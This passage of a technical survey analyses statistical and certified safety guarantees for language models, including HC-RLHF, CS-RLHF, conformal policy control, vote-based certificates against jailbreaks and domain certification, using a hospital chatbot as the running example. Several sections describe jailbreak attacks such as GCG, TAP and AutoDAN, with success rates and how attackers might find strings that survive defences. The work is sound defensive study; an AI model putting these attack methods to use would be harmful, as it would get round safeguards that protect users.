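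The algorithm makes a mistake only if it returns a model whose true g is above zero. It returns a model only when U ≤ 0, so a mistake requires g to be greater than U. U is an upper limit that falls below the true g with probability at most δ, so the probability of a mistake is also at most δ. This proof requires the candidate to be chosen without using the test prompts, because otherwise it might do better on those prompts than on others. The cost model should also not have been trained on the test prompts, because its scores on them might then be unrepresentative.

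The guarantee is that a training run has at most a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. It does not mean that 90% of answers are harmless, or that a model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. If a developer's training always produced models with an average cost just above the safety limit of zero, about one run in ten would return a model. Every returned model would be unsafe, yet the guarantee would hold.

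The guarantee also applies to only one run. If this developer tried ten times, with fresh test prompts each time, the chance of at least one unsafe model passing would be about 65%. Testing each candidate at δ = 0.01 would reduce that chance to 10% or less.

### Training under a pessimistic constraint

A candidate with an average cost only just below zero would often fail the test. HC-RLHF therefore trains under a stricter constraint:

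mean + K · s ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m.

B is the number of answers in a training batch, and each t is the quantile for its own sample size. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

With 32 answers on each of four processors and 4,000 test prompts, training uses a margin of K standard deviations, where K is between about 0.5 and 1, depending on whether B refers to one processor or all four. The final test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. If a model's cost has a standard deviation of 4, training aims for an average cost between −2 and −4, although −0.1 would be enough to pass.

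The constraint also changes which answers training discourages. Apart from a constant, the penalty for an answer with cost C is

λ · [C + K(C − μ)²/(2s)],

where μ is the current average cost and λ is a weight that rises while the model violates the constraint. With K = 0.5 and s = 4, an answer 2 points worse than average adds 0.25 through the squared term, and an answer 12 points worse adds 9. Training therefore puts extra pressure on rare, very costly answers, but the guarantee covers only the average.

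### What the experiments tested

The team applied HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same reward and cost models for both. The cost model scored 97 to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as harmless. When both methods' answers were scored as harmless, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

HC-RLHF used these same two models in training, so the comparisons with a separate judge are more informative. The main text calls this judge GPT-4, but an appendix calls it GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF.

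| Comparison | Llama-3.2-3B: win / tie / lose | Qwen2.5-3B: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, risky prompts in eight categories | 28 / 55 / 17 | 35 / 45 / 20 |
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55 / 15 / 30 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46 / 25 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

HC-RLHF is clearly more helpful by this measure, but the evidence that it is less harmful is weaker. On Llama it won 46 harmlessness comparisons and lost 29, and two equally harmless models would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Some or all of any gain may also come from HC-RLHF aiming for a lower harm score rather than from its statistical reasoning. Running Safe RLHF with a stricter limit on that score would have separated the two explanations.

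To check the guarantee, the team ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. All 30 models met the limit when evaluated on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, this result puts the failure rate below about 10% at 95% confidence, which only just supports the promised maximum of 10%.

More importantly, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training worked in this setting, but not that the test would catch an unsafe model. The team could check this without further training by taking a model with an average cost slightly above zero, testing it on many different samples of prompts and counting how often it passes. It should pass on at most 10% of the samples.

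In another experiment, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B on 72,000 prompts with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, and tested it on 4,000 prompts. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. These results are consistent with HC-RLHF leaving a margin and Safe RLHF not leaving one, though the team ran each setting only once.

### A mismatch when the threshold is not zero

The stricter limits expose an error in the algorithm as printed, which compares U with zero whatever the value of τ. Suppose the hospital sets τ = −4 and the candidate has an average cost of −2. The candidate violates the limit, since g = −2 + 4 = 2, but it would easily pass the test with 4,000 prompts.

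The proof contains the same mistake. It treats each cost as an unbiased estimate of g, which is true only when τ = 0. Subtracting τ from every cost before computing U, or equivalently requiring U ≤ τ, makes the proof work for any threshold. The results for the five limits don't depend on the mistake, because the team judged the models against the correct definition on separate data. But anyone who implements the method from the paper will need to make the correction.

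### What a cost of zero means

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two scores. If someone added 1 to every cost, the cost model would fit the comparisons equally well, but U for the hospital's candidate would rise from −0.24 to +0.76 and the candidate would fail.

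Safe RLHF includes extra loss terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues used only the standard comparison loss, so neither an average cost limit of zero nor one of −12 corresponds to a fixed level of harm. A hospital that wanted to use this test would first have to relate the cost scale to something it cares about, for instance by asking pharmacists to label a few hundred answers and checking which costs the dangerous ones receive.

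It could also replace the cost with a judge's 0-or-1 label J, so that τ becomes the highest failure rate the hospital will accept.

In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) address a related problem with POSTPI, an algorithm that also includes a safety test. They say it gives high-confidence guarantees on performance without direct knowledge of the true reward. The evidence still comes from human preferences, so the test could miss a harm that the people comparing answers fail to notice.

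### Averages and rare severe answers

Even with a meaningful scale, a specification based on average cost allows many harmless answers to offset a few dangerous ones. Suppose 98% of answers have a cost of −1 and 2% have a cost of 20. The average is −0.58, and with 400 test prompts the model would usually pass.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method replaces the limit on the average with a limit for every prompt and penalises each violation separately. They report that training this way improves safety across nearly all prompts, but this result is not a guarantee.

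The clearest examples of how much an average can mislead come from outside language. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One standard algorithm kept its mean cost at 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total cost. These figures don't apply to chat models, but a hospital could easily compute the same quantity from its own test answers.

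HC-RLHF's first author has since moved beyond the average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, say that limits on expected cost, including the one in HC-RLHF, control only one statistic and can miss rare catastrophic events. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of answers do not exceed, RAD requires

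∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The integral adds up the improvements at every level, from the mildest answers to the worst, and κ is the required total. A developer can give the worst answers more weight, which the paper suggests for uses such as medicine. In the paper's experiments, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and remained competitive on helpfulness.

The constraint counts improvements in safety but ignores declines, so with equal weights a model could satisfy it by making ordinary answers much safer while the worst ones became more dangerous. The paper acknowledges that a high value does not by itself guarantee that the new model is at least as safe at every level.

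Rare severe answers can also make the safety test unreliable. HC-RLHF's proof assumes that the average cost of the test answers follows a normal distribution, which is usually a good approximation for large samples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a cost of 1,000 and the others have a cost of −0.5. The true average is about +0.5, so the model is unsafe. However, a sample of 400 prompts contains none of the severe answers 67% of the time, and the model then passes easily. The probability of passing this unsafe model is therefore at least 67%, well above the intended limit of 10%.

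Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If all costs lie between a and b, the limit becomes

U = mean + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Testing without assuming normality requires a larger sample. If costs range from −20 to 20 with a mean of −0.5, a candidate needs about 7,400 test prompts to pass at δ = 0.1, compared with 107 under the t-based limit with a standard deviation of 4. A hospital that can generate test answers automatically could still run 7,400 prompts, so normality is probably the easiest of the method's assumptions to remove. A range this narrow already limits how wrong the t-based test can be, but it also prevents the cost model from scoring a fatal answer as much worse than a merely bad one.

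HC-RLHF also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which deployment may well change.

### What "certifiable" means in Certifiable Safe-RLHF

Another extension of Safe RLHF has a name that promises more than a statistical test. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable penalty weight of Safe RLHF with a fixed one. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

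J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0),

where J_R is the expected reward and J_C is the expected cost minus the limit d. The penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit.

Their theorem is that the model maximising this objective has an expected cost at most ε above d if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can take. The best model that respects the limit incurs no penalty, so a model that breaks the limit can score higher only if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the extra reward is at most R_max, so the excess cost is at most R_max/λ. With R_max = 10 and λ = 1,000, that is 0.01. But the theorem also allows negative rewards, in which case the extra reward can be as large as 2R_max and the excess cost can be twice the stated bound.

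More seriously, the theorem does not apply to the models people actually train. It describes the best possible solution, and nobody can show that reinforcement learning has found it for a network with billions of weights. Pandit and colleagues also use a moderate value of λ in practice, without using R_max to choose it. The theorem involves no test prompts or confidence level, so "certifiable" describes the training objective, and a hospital that receives a CS-RLHF model cannot use the theorem to check it. Pandit and colleagues also describe a separate guarantee for selecting among several answers while the model is in use.

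The more useful part of CS-RLHF for this purpose may be its cost model, which learns from absolute labels instead of comparisons. Pandit and colleagues point out that comparing two harmless answers still pushes one towards a higher cost. Safe RLHF's extra loss terms are meant to prevent this, but five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons and only five labels, so the comparisons can dominate.

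They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave a cost of 0.80 to an answer telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a tool, while their own model gave it 0.05. A hospital would have good reason to avoid a cost model that penalises warnings about overdoses for using the word "overdose".

The CS-RLHF cost model is a version of Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, that returns a score between 0 and 1. In a test on CS-RLHF answers to 1,000 prompts, it classified 898 as safe, and human experts confirmed 842 of those. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 230 as safe, of which the experts confirmed 217. The experts therefore confirmed about 94% of the answers each model classified as safe, but Safe RLHF's model rejected many more harmless answers. On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that includes harmless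 requests with alarming words, the new cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the two methods' answers, and the old one scored 0.07 and 0.32.

An error rate of 6% among approved answers is still high for medicine. It also affects the headline result on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, because the judge was the cost model that CS-RLHF had trained against. By that measure, CS-RLHF gave safe answers to 106 of 120 unseen jailbreaks and Safe RLHF to 22. When people compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF still did better, but by a much smaller margin. They judged its answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties.

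A developer could combine the two approaches by training with the CS-RLHF cost model and then running a distribution-free version of the HC-RLHF test on the finished model, preferably with labels from a different judge. CS-RLHF has no such final test, and its absolute cost scale would supply the meaningful zero that HC-RLHF lacks. With costs between 0 and 1 and 4,000 test prompts, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 0.017 to the average cost at δ = 0.1.

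### Limiting how far a model moves from a safe one

HC-RLHF either accepts or rejects a model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model already known to be safe to decide how much of a new model's behaviour to allow. Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold so that a stated limit holds on average for the next case, without assuming the data follow a particular distribution.

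Let π_0 be the safe model and π_1 the new one. Conformal policy control (CPC) gives each answer a probability proportional to

min(π_1(y | x), β · π_0(y | x)).

A small β reproduces the safe model, and a large β leaves the new model unconstrained. Suppose the safe model writes a cautious answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, while the new model does the reverse. With β = 1, each answer has a probability of 50%. With β = 1.5, the probability of the detailed answer rises to 60%. If detailed answers are harmful 5% of the time and cautious ones never are, the risk of a harmful answer at β = 1.5 is 3%.

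In reality the hospital would not know that 5%, so CPC estimates the risk from the safe model's past answers. It gives more weight to those that the mixed model would write more often. Starting from the smallest β, it moves upwards as long as

B · w_max + Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ ≤ α,

where ℓᵢ is the harm recorded for answer i, wᵢ is its weight, B is the greatest possible harm and α is the risk the user will accept. The weights, including w_max, add up to one. The first term is a reserve for the next answer, whose harm nobody has seen yet. With 99 past answers of equal weight and B = 1, the reserve alone is 1%, so the hospital could not ask for a lower risk without more data.

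The theorem then gives

E[harm] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one past case were replaced. With α = 3%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 4%. CPC searches upwards from the safe end because the estimated risk need not rise steadily with β. A search that started at the other end could stop at a value that looked safe by chance.

Unlike HC-RLHF's guarantee, CPC's averages over the past data used to choose β as well as over prompts. If half of all possible datasets led to a model with a 1% risk and half to one with a 5% risk, the average risk would be 3%. CPC would then meet a 3% limit, but the hospital would still have an even chance of receiving the 5% model. HC-RLHF limits the chance of returning such a model, but to do so it sometimes has to return no model at all. CPC can always return a model because it assumes there is a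 safe one to fall back on.

The experiments don't yet show that CPC works for a medical chatbot. The language model tested had only 14 million parameters and wrote 32-symbol sequences for an artificial design problem. Without control, more than 80% of the sequences soon broke the rules. CPC kept the rate near the chosen limit, but the best results came with limits above 60%, far higher than a hospital would accept. The exact weights also require too much computation, so the experiments used estimates that the theorem does not cover.

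The paper's medical test is of a related method that filters claims. The researchers split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into individual claims and removed those with low confidence scores, aiming to limit the average share of false claims among those that remained. A stricter filter can raise this share. If an answer contains two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from a third to a half. Earlier conformal methods could not guarantee a limit in such cases without extra steps that made them overcautious. Across 25 random splits of the data, the new filter kept the false share at or below the chosen limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. But as in the RLFR formula, every claim counts equally, so the filter could meet its limit and still delete a vital warning.

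CPC also needs the probabilities that both models assign to each answer, which a hospital that uses a model over the internet usually cannot obtain. The final test in HC-RLHF needs only the answers. The hospital could run it on any model, however the developer trained it, using its own patients' questions and labels from its own pharmacists. It would have to set the threshold before seeing any results and use fresh questions for each new version of the model. The resulting limit would still apply only to an average, so limiting the probability of a single harmful output requires other methods.

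## Guarantees that hold when the prompt is changed

The statistical test in HC-RLHF limits the average harmfulness score of a model's answers to ordinary questions, but people who want a harmful answer choose their wording to get one. Suppose the hospital's model gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request. Someone who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer, even though any single attempt will almost certainly get a safe one. Such attempts are so rare among patients' questions that they hardly affect the average.

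Automated attacks search much more efficiently than that. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. GCG, the string-searching attack from the harmfulness study, succeeded on 84% of harmful requests.

A worst-case guarantee makes a claim about every prompt in a stated set. In the simplest form,

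f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x in at most r tokens,

where f is the model's decision to answer or refuse, and r is called the certified radius. A single exception makes the claim false, however unlikely it is that a patient would ever type it. Nobody can check the claim by trying all the variants. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about three trillion variants that differ in exactly two places.

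### Voting on damaged copies

Randomised ablation avoids this by making many copies of the prompt, each with most of its tokens hidden at random. The system runs the model on each copy and refuses the prompt if the model refuses most of the copies.

An attacker who changes r tokens can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. Every other copy looks exactly as it would have looked without the attack, so its vote stays the same. If the prompt has n tokens and each copy shows k of them, the share of copies that the attacker touches is

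Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. In the worst case, all the touched copies used to vote for the right decision and now vote against it. The right decision's share then falls from p to p − Δ, and it keeps its majority if

p > 1/2 + Δ.

If a prompt has 20 tokens and each copy shows 5 of them, one changed token appears in 25% of the copies, so the original vote must exceed 75% for the guarantee to hold. With two changed tokens, about 45% of the copies contain at least one, and the vote must exceed about 95%. With three, the share rises to 60%, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

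Since the system can't run every possible copy, it estimates p from a random sample and uses a lower confidence limit. In this example, a unanimous vote of 128 copies would certify two tokens at 99.9% confidence.

### Training the model to read damaged text

A question with three-quarters of its words missing is hard to judge, and a model that has only seen complete text will often get it wrong. The vote then stays near 50%, and nothing can be certified. Noise-Augmented Alignment Tuning (NAAT), the fine-tuning method that Cheng and colleagues propose, trains the model on damaged prompts. It minimises

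E[−log P_θ(y | x̃)],

where x̃ is a prompt with a random share of its tokens hidden and y is the right decision.

This loss has a direct connection to the vote. With two possible decisions, a copy votes wrongly only if the model gives the right one a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69 on that copy. If the average loss over the copies of a prompt is ℓ, at most a share ℓ/0.69 of them can vote wrongly, so

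p ≥ 1 − ℓ/0.69.

In the 20-token example, a loss of 0.1 guarantees a vote of about 86%, which is enough for the guarantee to hold when one token is changed. Lowering the loss to 0.03 guarantees a vote of about 96%, which is enough for two changed tokens. But training lowers the average loss over many prompts, so the system still has to take a vote on each new prompt.

The method hides tokens by stopping the model from attending to them. It leaves them in place because deleting them would shift the positions of the rest. The system prompt and the chat template always stay visible to the model, on the assumption that an attacker cannot alter them.

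The experiments don't compare Llama with and without NAAT, so it is unclear how much the training raised the vote in practice. Cheng and colleagues trained on 80% of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. A model could fit those perfectly by refusing everything, and it would then have the largest possible certificate. The training therefore needs harmless prompts as well, and a certificate is of little use unless the model also answers harmless questions.

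### Results that the proof does not support

The paper's proof derives the condition above, but the theorem and the algorithm state a weaker one, which for two decisions amounts to p > Δ. The weaker condition cannot be right. Suppose the vote on the 20-token prompt is 60 to 40. Changing one token affects 25% of the copies, so the weaker condition holds, yet if 25 votes switch, the vote becomes 35 to 65 and the decision changes.

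The difference is large at the paper's recommended settings. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof would allow for a unanimous vote. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measures how useful the model remains.

| Tokens shown | GCG success | MMLU | Median radius reported | Most the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
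| 30% | 0.1% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 10% | – | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |

When each copy shows 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so the attacker can overturn any vote. The paper nevertheless calls this setting the "sweet spot" and reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens under GCG, with 73.5% of test prompts certified against any five changes. Even the condition printed in the paper cannot produce that average, because it would certify at most seven tokens with 100,000 unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence.

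The measured results do not depend on the theorem. At the 70% setting, the success rate fell from 69% to 0.8% for TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, and from 72% to 1.5% for AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts. For comparison, GCG succeeded 3.5% of the time against SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that alters random characters. The loss of usefulness is harder to judge, because the paper says it measures harmless use with MMLU but gives two figures for the 70% setting, 94.1% and 67.9%.

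The defence may work because the strings GCG finds are brittle and break when a third of the characters are hidden. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes this kind of brittleness. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces that fixed assumption with a probabilistic one, but the guarantee still depends on how attacks behave. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for strings that survive it, and a worst-case certificate is supposed to cover such attacks.

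Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 model calls for each certificate, and their full set of certification runs took about 450 hours of processor time on high-end chips. They also report a response time of 1.95 seconds, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. A response that fast can hardly include 100,000 calls, so everyday use presumably relies on a vote over far fewer. A hospital could run a few hundred short decisions per question, but to certify even one changed token, it would have to show the model less than half of each question.

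### CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, presents a method meant to keep the damaged text readable. The method first uses a language model to pick out the most important words of the input and drops the rest. It then replaces random words with synonyms from a dictionary and from lists of related words, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group.

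CluCERT needs no access to the model's internals, so the team could test it on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public interface, using 1,000 variants of each input. Its average certified radius was 1.58 words for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for sorting news by topic and 1.16 for school mathematics. RanMASK, a 2021 method that leaves the gaps empty, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same tasks. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as a method that uses a language model to fill the gaps.

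These radii are far smaller than those Cheng and colleagues report, and Wang and colleagues use the stricter condition. For two decisions it reads

p − (1 − p) > 2γΔ,

where γ is the largest share of touched copies whose vote can change. Setting γ to 1 gives the condition from the ablation proof. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but nobody knows its true value. Wang and colleagues set it to roughly p, which assumes that copies showing the changed word vote like all the others. That is least likely for the words that matter most. In "not a good film", the copies that still show "not" will be right more often than the rest, so an attacker who changes "not" can overturn more votes than the formula allows for.

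Using synonyms causes a more basic problem. The proof requires that a hidden word has no influence on the copy, but choosing a synonym requires knowing the hidden word. If an attacker changes "paracetamol" to "ibuprofen", the copies that hide the word may now contain a synonym for ibuprofen. Also, the radius applies to the shortened text, and changing one word in the original could make the language model keep a different set of words. The published radii are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

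The gains under attack were moderate. TextBugger, an attack that makes small changes to spelling and wording, still changed 41% of the film-review decisions made by Vicuna, an open model, compared with 52% with RanMASK.

### Keeping the model on its subject

Domain certification restricts the answer and puts no limit on how the prompt may change. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health-service chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters.

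Their algorithm, VALID, uses a second and much smaller language model, the guide, which has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The guide never sees the prompt. The main model writes an answer y with probability P(y | x), and the guide computes G(y), the probability that it would have written the same text unprompted. The system returns the answer only if

log₂(P(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ c · |y|,

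where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and c is a threshold. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer. The test compares how natural the text is for each model. An explanation of tax fraud may come easily to the main model, but the guide has read only medicine and finds it very improbable.

The bound takes two steps. If an answer fails the test, the system never returns it. If it passes, rearranging the test gives P(y | x) ≤ 2^(c|y|) · G(y), and this is also the most that the chance of writing it can be on any one attempt. Adding up T attempts gives

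Pr(system returns y | x) ≤ T · 2^(c|y|) · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for a polite question and for the worst string an attacker can find.

With c = 4 and one attempt, the limit for a 20-token answer about tax is 2⁸⁰ · 2⁻¹²⁰, or about one in a trillion, if the guide gives each token an average probability of 1/64. If the answer is about medicines and the average is 1/8, the formula gives more than 1 and so imposes no limit.

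The medical experiment used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 questions and answers based on medical research papers. The off-topic answers came from a general reading-comprehension dataset with its medical categories removed. At the threshold that best separated the two groups, the test rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of medical ones. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in the sample required a stricter threshold, which rejected 15% of medical answers.

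### A better guide

A guide trained from scratch on one subject has limited language understanding. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead start from a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters. This model also assigns fairly high probability to off-topic text, so they fine-tune it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 non-medical ones. One version of their method, PRISM-GA, raises the probability of the medical answers and lowers that of the rest. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier that scores each answer. The derivation above works for any positive score that does not depend on the prompt, so the limit still holds if the score replaces G(y) throughout.

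Both teams report results on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. A question counts as answered correctly if the main model picks the right short answer and the guide also accepts the reference explanation.

| System | No limit | Limit of 10⁻⁵ | Limit of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues report it | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues report it | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
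| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two sets of results for VALID differ greatly, although Zhang and colleagues used the published guide. One possible reason is that the two teams used different samples of off-topic answers. Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so both teams set the threshold by the worst one in a finite sample. Zhang and colleagues drew their sample from a wider range of sources, including real conversations with ChatGPT. If this is the reason, a hospital could get a much weaker guarantee than it expected once someone found an off-topic answer worse than any in the sample.

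When Llama wrote the answers itself, which is closer to real use, PRISM-GA caught 97.6% of off-topic answers and wrongly rejected 3.1% of medical ones. VALID caught 90.5% and wrongly rejected 9.4%. PRISM-GA also did better on real conversations from two collections that the guide had not trained on.

### One answer or a whole subject

The guarantee limits the probability of each individual answer, but there are many ways to explain tax fraud. If each of 100,000 explanations has a probability of 10⁻⁵, the model always gives one of them. The problem is worse for long answers, because any particular text of 100 tokens is already very unlikely.

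Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the total over all forbidden answers. They still suggest that a service with ten requests per second could accept a limit of 10⁻⁹ if it tolerates one off-topic answer a year from its test sample. That service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the limit for one particular answer is about 0.3 occurrences a year, which is within the target. For a sample of 1,000 answers, however, the limits add up to about 315 a year. The measured rejection rates are therefore more informative for the hospital than the certificate, although they don't guarantee protection against attack.

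The guide also judges only an answer's subject. Emde and colleagues expect that it often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they describe their method as "shushing" a model, not aligning it. "You can safely take both" is a medical answer whether or not the cold remedy contains paracetamol. Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness by reversing the correct PubMedQA answers and having a language model write convincing explanations for them. VALID's guide ranked a false answer as more suspect than a true one 80% of the time, and PRISM-BC did so 92% of the time. The untuned Llama model scored 84%, higher than VALID's guide, which was trained from scratch.

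Because the guide does not receive the prompt, it also accepts an answer that fits the subject but not the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot can properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often to file tax reports, but the guide would also accept that answer to a question about how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the topic in its answer. The hospital could train its model to repeat drug names, so that the answer identifies the medicine for both the guide and the patient.

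Like CPC, VALID needs the main model's probability for every answer, which many hosted services do not provide.

### Rewording, long conversations and wrong decisions

A certificate for two changed tokens covers a misspelt drug name or a replaced word. It does not cover a patient who rephrases the question, since a paraphrase can change nearly every token. Insertions are also a problem for randomised ablation. Cheng and colleagues include them among the attacks they want to cover, but their proof compares the two prompts position by position. An extra word at the beginning shifts all the others, so almost every token counts as changed. GCG usually adds its string to the request, so even a valid certificate for a few replaced tokens would not cover the attack in its usual form.

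The number of changed tokens that a vote can certify does not grow with the length of the prompt. If each copy shows a quarter of the tokens, a vote can certify at most two changed tokens, whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 2,000. To cover 100 changed tokens in a conversation of 2,000, each copy could show only about 13 tokens, and no fine-tuning will teach a model to judge a conversation from 13 scattered tokens. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* treats attacks spread over several turns as a separate threat and cites evidence that they can raise success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

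VALID does better here because its limit holds whatever came earlier in the conversation. But an attacker can keep asking, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of a particular answer becomes about 1% over 1,000 requests.

The vote also settles only whether to refuse. If the majority decides to answer, the model still has to write the text, and the certificate does not guarantee that the advice is right. The certified decision can also be wrong. If the model wrongly agrees to help with a dangerous request, a radius of two means that it will also agree to every version with up to two changed tokens. In their test, Cheng and colleagues count a certificate only when the decision is correct, but this requires labelled prompts, which the hospital will not have for questions that patients have yet to ask.

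Some changes to a prompt should change the decision. The hospital's model may answer "Can an adult take 1,000 mg of paracetamol?", but it should send the same question about an infant to a clinician at once. If "adult" and "infant" are single tokens, a certificate of radius one on the first question guarantees that the second gets the same decision. The hospital should therefore collect pairs of questions in which one word changes what is safe, and check that the model handles the two differently. A certificate that covers both questions in a pair is evidence of a fault.

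## Bounding the probability of a harmful output

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so one patient may get a good answer to a question while the next gets a dangerous answer to exactly the same question. For a fixed prompt x, the hospital would want to know

p = Pr(J(x, y) = 1),

the probability that the judge J labels the model's answer y harmful. The VALID certificate limits only the probability of each particular answer, while p is the total over all the harmful ones.

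### What repeated sampling can show

The simplest approach is to send the prompt n times and count the harmful answers. If the answers are independent, the count k follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson interval gives limits on p. Its ends, p_L and p_U, solve

Pr(k or more harmful answers | p_L) = α/2,
Pr(k or fewer harmful answers | p_U) = α/2,

where 1 − α is the confidence level. The interval leaves out only those values of p that would make the observed count very surprising. Unlike the t-based limit in HC-RLHF, it needs no normal approximation, so it is valid for small samples and rare harms.

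With 4 harmful answers in 3,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.036% to 0.34%. With none, the lower end is zero, because a model that never gives a harmful answer would produce the same result. If the hospital wants only an upper limit, it can put the whole 5% on that side:

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

3,000 harmless answers in a row show only that p, the probability of a harmful answer, is below about 0.1%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If 10,000 patients a year ask this question, about ten harmful answers a year would be consistent with the test.

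Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, add that the interval jumps with each harmful answer instead of narrowing steadily. A tester who keeps sampling until the interval looks good therefore loses the guarantee, so the hospital should set the number of answers in advance.

### The tree of possible answers

Estimates based on sampling do not use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, although anyone who runs an open model can read them. These probabilities define a tree whose root is the empty answer and whose branches each add a token. The probability of any beginning of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. If the model always stops eventually, this product also equals the total probability of all complete answers that start that way.

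The whole tree is too large to examine, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible answers of 32 tokens. But for some properties, a harmful beginning makes every continuation harmful. For example, the hospital's filter looks for daily paracetamol doses above 4,000 mg, so once the model has written "5,000 mg a day", the answer is harmful whatever follows. The search can count the probability of that whole branch as harmful without exploring it further. It can count only complete answers as safe, because the next token may make a safe beginning harmful.

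Suppose a search has found harmful branches with a total probability of 0.02 and safe answers with a total of 0.90. The remaining 0.08 is unexplored. If all of it is safe, p is 0.02, and if all of it is harmful, p is 0.10. Therefore

0.02 ≤ p ≤ 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10.

These are sound bounds, so they have no confidence level.

The hospital could narrow the interval by sampling only from the unexplored part. If 300 such answers were all harmless, the hospital could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of that part is harmful. The upper limit would then fall from 0.10 to about 0.021, but it would again be a statistical bound.

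Many medical properties do not fit this scheme, because a later part of an answer can make an earlier part safe. "You can take both" is dangerous advice on its own, but not if the answer continues "as long as your cold remedy contains no paracetamol". For such properties, the judge must evaluate the complete answer. The bounds stay sound, but the search can no longer discard a whole branch at once.

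### How BEAVER explores the tree

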